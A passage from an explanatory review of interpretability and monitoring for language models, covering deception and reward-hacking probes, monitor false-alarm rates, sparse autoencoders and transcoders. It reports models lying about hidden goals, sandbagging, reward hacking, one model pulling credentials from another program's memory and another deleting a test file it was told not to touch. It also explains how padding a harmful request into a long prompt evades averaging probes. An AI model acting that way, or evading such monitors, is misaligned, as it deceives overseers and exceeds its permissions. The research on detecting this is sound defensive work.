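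Causal tests therefore only partly answer the old objection. They can show that a direction affects the output in a particular task, but not that the probe's label correctly describes that direction. In the scrambled-hint experiment, a direction fitted to meaningless labels produced most of the same effect.

### Catching lies

None of this matters much to someone who only wants an alarm, since a smoke detector doesn't have to sense the cause of a fire. But the probe does have to work on cases that differ from its training examples, and researchers have tested this hardest for deception.

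Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the best-known deception probe in 2025. They told a model to be honest or deceptive, gave it factual statements with the last five words cut off, and trained a linear probe on the last five tokens that remained. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, and its threshold is meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. They then tested the probe on scenarios in which the model deceived without being told to, such as one about insider trading, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt this design at the UK's AI Security Institute for *Did you lie?* (2026).

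Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. The threshold alone accounted for the difference, which is a good reason to distrust any detection rate reported without a careful explanation of how the threshold was set.

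They also tested the probe on models trained to lie. Some of these models had learned to treat every user as a woman. Such a model used feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) was 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell, but 0.52, about chance, on the trained lies. The probe still had some signal, since it ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but its threshold no longer separated the two well.

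Training may not be the main reason for the drop. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender lies with a prompt instead of training, the probe was near chance again, which suggests that it had learned to recognise only some kinds of lie. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The choice of runs gave that model an advantage, because the researchers had used the chain of thought to verify the hidden beliefs and discarded runs in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of them.

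A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and nobody can directly check what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Some may have learned only to give a false reply on cue, in which case a probe that doesn't flag the reply as a lie may be right.

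A probe can also respond to something other than the concept it is meant to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team hid deliberately underperforming models among normal ones, and a second team tried to find them. Deception probes correctly flagged one of the hidden models, but they also responded to unrelated behaviours that the first team had trained in as distractions. The second team identified the cause of these false positives but found no way to correct for them.

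### More data and bigger probes

The most encouraging results come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers thought earlier probes had been trained on too narrow a range of lies, so they assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including deception games, answers given under pressure and false reports of what a tool had returned. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, usually one that contradicts something earlier in the same transcript, so the researchers seldom had to separately establish what the model believed. They also trained larger probes that combine information from several layers and many tokens.

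They tested these probes on agents that had a normal task and, in some runs, secret instructions to also do something harmful. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in the answer "No" and then "Yes", and compared the probe's scores for the two answers.

The detectors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector scores 100% and a useless one 50%. The best probes reached 98.7% and 98.0% on two sets of tasks, against 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest language-model monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The gap was larger when thresholds were set to flag 1% of harmless steps. On the biggest Qwen model, one probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built on Kimi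 K3, a leading open-weight model. Those thresholds came from the test data, so the rates might not hold in deployment. All the probes did far worse on the smallest models.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested hidden goals, using seven of the models from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. They asked each model about a goal it had and about goals it didn't have, and the model denied them all. AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models, 81% and 83% on the two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 63% on the one trained to underperform at maths. This is an improvement on near-chance accuracy, but the test was also somewhat easier because they kept only lies that a reader of the chain of thought could spot.

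A simpler method did just as well as the probe on the hidden goals. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". This method's median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe, so it isn't clear that the probe's added complexity helped in that experiment.

The eighth model shows a limit that more data may not remove. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but to behave normally with free users. When the model denied having this goal, the probe caught 94% of the lies told to business customers but only 2% of those told to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the version of the model that talks to free users might be said not to believe it has the goal. If so, the probe made no mistake, but an auditor logged in as a free user would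 have learned almost nothing from it about Bird Labs.

### Catching reward hacking

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports it in 50 to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three common tests of AI agents. The post defines it broadly, including reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution as well as outright cheating.

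Goodfire built its probe from simple synthetic examples of code, using the difference-of-means method. To check that the resulting direction tracked more than a quirk of those examples, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One was about computer makers designing processors to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another described an image-processing system that hid information in its output so that it could cheat later. These passages have little in common with the synthetic code except the idea of gaming a measure, so the direction seems to generalise, although well-chosen passages don't give an error rate. Goodfire also reports that its probes catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss.

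Intervention experiments strengthen the case. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) used a similar probe to decide when to intervene. When an activation moved too far along the reward-hacking direction, the researchers pushed it back. This reduced reward hacking, and directions extracted from coding tasks also worked on tasks in ordinary language. In this experiment, the concept the probe detects seems closely tied to something that drives the behaviour.

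### Why long prompts defeat simple probes

A model produces one activation for each token in a text, so any probe that judges a whole conversation needs a rule for combining the per-token scores. The usual rule is to average them, which can fail completely on long prompts.

Suppose a probe scores every token of a harmful request 4 and every ordinary token −1. A 500-token harmful request averages 4 on its own. If an attacker pastes it into a 900,000-token prompt full of harmless code, the average drops to about −0.997, almost the same as the −1 that a harmless prompt would get.

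When Kramár and colleagues ran this test for Gemini, they trained two probes on short prompts, where both worked reasonably well. On long prompts, the averaging linear probe missed 99.13% of the hidden attacks. A more flexible probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.88%.

Using the highest token score instead of the average prevents other tokens from diluting the signal, but it gives a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens 900,000 chances to produce a high score by accident. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts.

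The design they chose for further testing scores each run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result, so a short harmful passage stands out but a single odd token usually doesn't. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts. Training an ordinary probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. The new design still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another language model had disguised inside a story.

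Hollinsworth and colleagues found a related problem with agents. On the longer tasks, general questions about misbehaviour produced false alarms, so they had to replace them with "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" The specific question worked, but it required them to know what sort of misbehaviour they were looking for.

### Does a monitor need the model's original activations?

A model's activations add no information beyond the model and the text it has processed, because anyone with both could recompute them. At best, activations make that information easier to extract. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) states this argument as a theorem. It is a reason for caution about the common description of probes as revealing things that a model doesn't put into words.

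In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (October 2026), Oldfield, Im and colleagues gave models questions along with the user's opinion and trained monitors to predict whether the opinion had changed the answer. Some monitors used activations from the original run. Others used activations that the same model produced when it reread a transcript that had been paraphrased, reformatted as a single message, or introduced with an extra instruction. The monitors were small trainable additions to the model, considerably more powerful than linear probes.

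Access to the original activations helped consistently, but only slightly. For one Qwen model, AUROC was 0.96 with the original activations, 0.95 with the reformatted transcript and 0.88 with the paraphrase. The average gain over the best alternative was never more than 0.014, but the gain was often larger on questions where paraphrasing changed the model's behavior. The details of a particular run probably matter most in those cases, so the small average may understate how useful the original activations are to someone investigating an incident. The experiment used two-way choices without written reasoning, and results could differ on longer tasks.

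In every version, the monitor had access to the model itself, so the result doesn't show that reading the text is enough. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that gave the same denial of the same goal, when one was lying and the other was honest. A reader could not have told which was which from the text alone, but a probe on the activations distinguished them with an AUROC of 99.5%. The two results are consistent if most of the useful information is in how the model processes a text and little of it is unique to the original run.

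### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, and 100 of them involve the misconduct that a probe is meant to detect. The probe catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which would be a very good result by the standards of this section.

- real cases flagged: 95% of 100 = 95
- harmless conversations flagged: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- share of alarms that are real: 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

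About 1 alarm in 106 is real, even though the probe is working properly, because harmless conversations outnumber real cases by about 10,000 to one. The same probe's alarms would be far more reliable for reward hacking as common as Goodfire found it. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, 99% of alarms are real.

For half of the alarms in the first example to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly 1 in 10,000. Showing that the rate is that low takes a lot of data. Gao uses a standard result that a developer must set a threshold on at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that it flags no more than 5% of harmless cases. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the same formula requires about 30,000 cases. The guarantee holds only if future traffic resembles the cases used to set the threshold.

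A probe with a high AUROC can still fail as an alarm, because AUROC doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. Gao trained a probe to predict whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, and let the agent attempt each case ten times. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but with its threshold set in advance to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Other probes in the same test were set to allow 10% but raised false alarms in 19 to 20% of cases. Gao's test was small, and probes did much better on two of the other three benchmarks.

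False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because each task gives the probe many chances to be wrong. If a probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in ten steps is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a 1% false-alarm rate for single steps. By the same arithmetic, that rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 39% of innocent 50-step runs, though errors within one task are unlikely to be fully independent.

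Developers deal with this by adding a second check on the conversations a probe flags. Suppose a language model reviews the 10,094 flagged conversations in the first example, and it also catches 95% of real cases and clears 99% of harmless ones. About 90 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain, few enough for people to review. The true figures would be worse, since a conversation the probe misclassifies is more likely than average to be misclassified by a language model too. Kramár and colleagues used a version of this method that relied on the probe alone for clear cases and sent only uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. When they set the threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad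 as a missed attack.

### What probes are good for

Probes suit live monitoring for a known concern because they need little extra computation. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds only a few multiplications per token. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor with similar accuracy. The cyber-misuse probe that Alfano and colleagues built has about 350,000 parameters and monitors a model with 501 billion. It slowed the model's output by 0.6% in a test where the probe had an extra processor to itself. In another test, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a Kimi K3 text monitor. Unlike a linear probe, it carries a running memory from token to token, and training it took more than a million labelled passages.

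A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, so a new model generally needs a new probe, and even an update can make an old one less accurate. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) partly solves this by describing each activation in terms of its distance from a few hundred reference examples, which any model can process. Probes built this way kept, on average, at least 85% of their advantage over chance when moved to a different model, but some transfers failed even though the new model's activations contained the relevant information.

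Auditors can use probes to decide where to look, provided they treat a high score as a lead. In an incident investigation, a probe can show that activations associated with deception appeared at a certain step. It can't show how they arose or whether they led to the model's action.

Somebody has to name a concern before a probe can be trained to detect it, and no amount of data removes that limit. If a model has developed a habit that nobody has thought of, there are no labelled examples of it, and even excellent probes for deception, hacking and cyber misuse could fail to detect it.

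## Do sparse autoencoders recover the concepts a model uses?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover some of the concepts a model uses but miss or distort many others, and the usual quality tests don't show which features to trust. An SAE learns a dictionary of feature directions from millions of activations, without a researcher naming any concept in advance.

### From an activation to a list of features

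An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list z of feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices W and the constants b. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model whose activations each contain 2,304 numbers. Depending on the version, 80 to 320 features were active for a typical token.

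With that many directions and no other constraint, an SAE could rebuild activations well without its features meaning anything. Training therefore minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all the features. λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

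The penalty makes an SAE underestimate the strength of the features it finds. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature at strength 1, and λ is 0.1. The loss at strength z is then (1 − z)² + 0.1z, which is lowest at z = 0.95. The top-k variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and minimising only the reconstruction error. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes this variant as common in recent work. It keeps the k highest strengths for each activation and sets the others to zero.

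SAEs became popular with interpretability researchers in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained one on a one-layer language model. Early studies of small models found features for Arabic text, DNA sequences and legal terms. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Anthropic also amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into all its answers. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) recounts that some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check claims such as "a model will never lie".

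### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, a researcher collects the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. Since nobody can do this by hand for 73,728 features, language models do most of the labeling. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such passages for each feature they sampled and asked for a short description. They then gave the description to a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini, along with 100 test passages, half of which activated the feature. It had to pick out the passages that did. Its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score, and guessing would score 0.5.

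This score measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active. It doesn't measure whether the model uses the feature, and it depends on which passages go into the test. Peng and colleagues point out that a vague description may separate the strongest passages from random text, while a very narrow one may miss passages that activate the feature moderately.

Most feature names failed a strict test in *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026), which used an SAE to find medical concepts in clinical trial plans. One language model named each feature, and a second used the name to find held-out passages that activated the feature. Shen kept a name only if the second model's choices had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the real activations. Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 (16%) passed.

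### How sparsity merges concepts

An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still learn the wrong features, because the sparsity penalty favours descriptions with fewer active parts. For example, suppose a model represents "starts with S" as direction A, (1, 0), and whatever is specific to the word "short" as direction B, (−0.5, 0.87), the same directions as red and green in the earlier colour example. The word "short" has both properties, so its activation is the sum, (0.5, 0.87), which also has a length of about 1.

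An SAE with room for two features could learn A and B. It could also learn A and a merged feature that points along (0.5, 0.87):

| Word | Activation | Penalty with A and B | Penalty with A and merged feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sail" (A only) | (1, 0) | 1 (A) | 1 (A) |
| "short" (A and B) | (0.5, 0.87) | 2 (A and B) | 1 (merged feature) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly, so their reconstruction error is the same. The merged version has the lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it, even though the model in this example stores A and B separately. Training a top-k SAE similarly favours merging, because the merged feature takes up one of the k places, while separate features would take up two.

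The merged version works only if the encoder switches A off for "short". If the encoder's weights for A are (1, 0.58), "short" gives 1 × 0.5 + 0.58 × 0.87, or about 1, so A is active. If the weights are (1, −0.58), the result is about 0, so A is off. Both sets of weights give 1 for "sail". A researcher who read the passages that activated A most strongly would find words like "sail" and "seven", label the feature "starts with S", and have no reason to suspect that A is off for "short".

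Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this problem feature absorption and found a case just like it in Gemma-2-2B. One feature appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). It was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction was about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as the first feature's, but it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the spelling information.

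The researchers confirmed this by removing features while the model gave the first letter of "short". Removing the "short" feature had a much larger effect than removing any other. After they took out the part of that feature that pointed towards "starts with S", removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the information that the word starts with S, but the SAE represented that information as part of the "short" feature.

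Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released. Wider and sparser SAEs generally had more of it, and no SAE feature matched a linear probe at detecting first letters. They consider their measure an underestimate, since it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes its place. Such gaps hardly matter for first letters, but a feature labelled "deception" could likewise be active on most lies and inactive on one common kind that has its own feature.

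Sparse autoencoders cannot recover some concepts, even in principle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two concepts always occur together in the data, no method based only on reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### Is there one correct set of features?

The size of the dictionary also affects what its features mean. Suppose B sometimes occurs without A. An SAE with two features then needs separate ones for A and B, because strengths can't be negative and so it can't rebuild B alone by subtracting A from the merged feature. An SAE with three features can keep those two and add the merged one, which lowers the penalty on texts with both concepts. In the larger SAE, the features for A and B are then no longer active on those texts, although the model is the same.

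Leask and colleagues concluded that SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning a single set of basic parts that every good decomposition would find. A feature from a small SAE often splits into several in a larger one, as when "math" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Bussmann and colleagues, as described by Chanin and colleagues, trained a second SAE on the first one's feature directions and split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". It isn't obvious whether the model uses "Einstein" as one concept or as a bundle of others, and reconstruction error doesn't show which.

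Even with the size fixed, the features an SAE learns depend partly on the random numbers training starts from. To measure how much, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only those starting numbers. They matched each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other and counted it as shared if the two pointed within about 45 degrees of each other in both the encoder and the decoder.

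The SAEs shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had about 131,000 features. Training more SAEs increased the overlap only slowly. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The feature matched to it in the second run was active on characters inside longer words and was poorly explained. Someone who trained only the second SAE would not have found a close equivalent of the first feature.

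Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between runs fell as the number of features grew, within the range they tested. Runs might differ because a model has far more concepts than an SAE has features, so each run finds a different selection of real ones. If so, larger SAEs should at some point start to agree, but they didn't in this range. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations, but that its features aren't a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

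Agreement between runs also depends on the SAE's design. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used the penalty and smaller dictionaries found that runs shared over 90% of their features. But features that runs agree on can still be wrong. For example, two runs could both merge "short" and "starts with S" into one feature.

### Comparisons with random baselines

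Researchers don't know in advance which concepts a real model uses, so they usually judge SAEs by indirect measures such as reconstruction error and interpretability scores. One way to test these measures is to apply them where there are few or no concepts to find.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models after replacing the models' parameters with random numbers, which erased everything the models had learned. In many settings, especially with larger models, the SAE features still got interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models. In a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell to about chance.

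A likely reason is that language is already sparse before a model processes it, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence. Suppose the input x is a mixture of directions D with a few non-zero strengths z, so that x = D · z. If a network multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is W · x = (W · D) · z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE can still recover the sparse structure. Its features would then describe the text more than anything the model had learned. Heap and colleagues show in toy experiments that random networks can preserve or even increase this sparsity, but they don't establish which of these effects explains their results.

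Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the randomised models mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. The average interpretability score didn't reflect this difference, but they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the model. In their main baseline, every feature started in a random direction and had to stay within about 37 degrees of it throughout training. The table compares typical scores for this baseline and ordinary SAEs.

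| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy at detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row comes from tests of changing one fact without changing another, such as making the model place Paris in Japan instead of France while still giving French as the city's language. The baseline did as well on these tests as the ordinary SAE.

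However, a baseline with "near random" directions can still learn a good deal. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, so a direction that can turn by 37 degrees can end up far closer to a real concept than it would by chance. The baseline's encoder was also free to learn which texts should activate each feature. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the share of variation reproduced fell to 0.58 and success at editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Even then, in at least one setting, a single feature detected a concept as well as one from an ordinary SAE. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck.

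Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others, as in real models. Each SAE was given the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. All four types reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and top-k, the best, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. When every direction was equally common, top-k recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered 3 of the 3,200.

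This is the most direct evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features. It should worry anyone looking for dangerous behaviour, since the relevant concepts may well be rare. But the artificial directions were random and independent of one another, so the percentages may not carry over to real models. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

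Shen's November 2026 results are more favourable to SAEs. Shen compared features from an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B with the model's own neurons and with an untrained dictionary of random directions. For each set, Shen trained a probe to predict whether clinical trials would be completed, then had a language model name the features the probe relied on. The names passed the strict test for 46% of the SAE features, 25% of the neurons and 20% of the random directions. In a harder version that included weakly activating passages, the figures were 25%, 7% and 4%.

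Shen also checked the features against labels from medical experts, who had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy, in the entry criteria of 1,000 trials. For 58 of the attributes, the best SAE feature had an F1 score above 0.5 on trials that hadn't been used to choose it. The random dictionary reached that score for 19 attributes and the neurons for 5.

These results are compatible with those of Korznikov and colleagues, because Shen's random dictionary was a much weaker baseline than one that can learn. Together they suggest that training brings an SAE closer to concepts that people recognise, and that average scores on standard tests greatly understate this effect. But Shen's evidence comes from one SAE at one layer of one model, and most features still failed the strict test.

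### A label doesn't tell you what a feature does

A correct label still wouldn't show how a feature affects behaviour. For example, a user asked an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the model didn't have the credentials to sign it. It searched the computer for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. Anthropic's system card reports that an SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at intervals throughout, most strongly when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

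Anthropic steered the model by both suppressing and amplifying the feature, and the model searched for credentials less often in both cases. With the feature suppressed, the model didn't consider inspecting the other program and pursued the task by ordinary means. With the feature amplified, it often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. The label alone wouldn't have predicted both results, since it could suggest that amplifying the feature makes the model more reckless and suppressing it makes the model safer, or the opposite if the feature works as a warning.

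In Astral Codex Ten's account, suppressing such features made the model more aggressive, which doesn't match the experiment in the system card. The blog was right that the features can restrain the model, since according to the system card they encourage misconduct in some contexts and inhibit it in others. In some other tests, moderate amplification made misconduct more common, but stronger amplification made it rarer. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the risky action and disapproval of it, so a small increase may lead the model to consider the action and a large one may trigger a refusal. An engineer who relied on the label could easily have adjusted the feature in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount.

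Features with almost identical labels can also have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describe two features that were both active when a model had to name the colour of grass. They came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features researchers label in the same way. Both features were active on the word "green" and in similar contexts, but only suppressing the second changed the answer, from green to red. The first turned out to concern the codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

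The difference showed in what each feature fed into. The first mostly influenced later features for the digits of colour codes, while the second influenced features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". Anthropic tested whether such connections help predict which feature will steer an answer. It assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one in each group that steered the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activated each feature most. This improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature directly promotes and the feature's connections to later features.

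Anthropic chose these features because they looked alike, so labels will often do better on other features, and ten groups is a small sample. But the standard evidence for a label gave results barely better than guessing here, and many errors remained even with the fuller description.

### Finding concepts nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best at discovering unknown concepts, while simpler methods such as probes usually work better for concepts that people can name in advance. The weaknesses of SAEs are less of a problem in discovery because researchers can check each idea separately. A misleading label may waste some time, but it need not lead to a false conclusion.

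Movva and colleagues, whose work Peng and colleagues review, used SAEs in this way to study texts. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines and looked for features that predicted how many readers would engage with a headline. They did the same with speeches in the US Congress, looking for features that distinguished the parties. The speech features included one for criticism of congressional inaction and another for price-gouging in energy markets. Nobody had to suggest these topics beforehand, and social scientists can test them as ordinary hypotheses.

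The same approach can reveal where one language model outperforms another. *BehaviorBox* (2025) combines a numerical representation of each word in context with the probability each model gave that word. An SAE trained on the combined data can learn features for specific kinds of text on which the models differ, including some that no existing benchmark was designed to test.

For safety researchers, the main practical problem is the number of active features. If 100 features are active for each token, a 500-token answer produces 50,000 activations to examine, and many of them concern grammar or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes a simple remedy, averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and training the SAE on the averages. The same answer then produces only 100 active features.

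The researchers tried this on a model that had answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The correct answer is 88. The strongest features from an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, but the strongest feature from the averaged version was about wrong answers to number puzzles. An auditor could have noticed the mistake from this feature without looking for errors. However, the averaged version loses detail. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to identify a turn among ten from the turn's features, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged version and 95% with the ordinary one.

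SAEs also help auditors understand behaviour they have already noticed. While the model searched for credentials, the active features included one for persisting after a failure, one for switching to a fallback method, and one that is usually active on phrases like "jackpot". Based on these features, Anthropic hypothesised that the model's drive to complete the task had outweighed its sense of risk, though it describes this as speculation.

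Failing to find a feature is much weaker evidence than finding one, because the SAE's dictionary may lack it. During training, Mythos once deleted a test file despite being told not to modify any. A separate tool that translates activations into words described concern about grading at roughly a tenth of the tokens, although the model never mentioned grading in its text. Anthropic found SAE features for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader, and suspects that its SAE was too small to have learned one.

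## Can transcoders trace how a model computes an answer?

Transcoders can reveal real intermediate steps in a model's computation, but they miss many others. A transcoder can also reach the model's answer by steps the model never took. Researchers turned to transcoders because an SAE's list of features doesn't show how one feature led to another.

### Predicting an MLP's output from its input

Suppose an SAE finds a "Dallas" feature in an early layer and a "Texas" feature in a later one. To learn whether the first caused the second, a researcher has to trace the first feature's effect through the MLPs in between. An SAE feature is usually a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its effect on later layers depends on what else the activation contains. A connection measured on one prompt may therefore not hold on another.

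A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. It has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE, but an SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, while a transcoder takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec · z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used this design to trace connections between features. Each feature i writes along a direction d_i (its column of W_dec), and each later feature j reads with a set of weights e_j (its row of W_enc). If both are on the same token, the direct contribution of i to j is

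z_i × (d_i · e_j)

Only z_i, the strength of the earlier feature, depends on the prompt. For example, if d_i is (0.5, 0.2, 0) and e_j is (0.8, 0.5, 0.3), their dot product is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The earlier feature then adds 2 to the later feature's score (its value before the ReLU) at strength 4, and 0.5 at strength 1.

The fixed part of the formula should give a wiring diagram that holds for every prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found such diagrams hard to read. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Researchers therefore mostly trace one prompt at a time, because few features are active on any single prompt.

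Transcoders don't seem to be worse than SAEs at finding sparse features. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained both with the same architecture at six places in the image generator FLUX.1. At equal sparsity, the transcoders' reconstruction error was similar or slightly lower. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports a clearer advantage in language models for "skip transcoders", which add a linear route from input to output.

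### Features that write to several layers

A model may strengthen the same concept over many layers, which makes a trace long and repetitive. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven features in a row that all stood for Copenhagen. They shortened such chains with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

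ŷ_ℓ = W(1→ℓ) · a₁ + W(2→ℓ) · a₂ + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) · a_ℓ

Here a_k is the list of feature strengths at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) is the decoder from layer k to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty of λ · tanh(c · ‖W_i‖ · a_i) for each feature i, where ‖W_i‖ is the combined length of the feature's decoder vectors. The tanh function levels off at 1, so this penalty, unlike the simple SAE penalty, hardly weakens features that are already strong.

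With this design, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features contributed to other features and to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a prompt that breaks off just before naming the capital of the state Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds "Austin".

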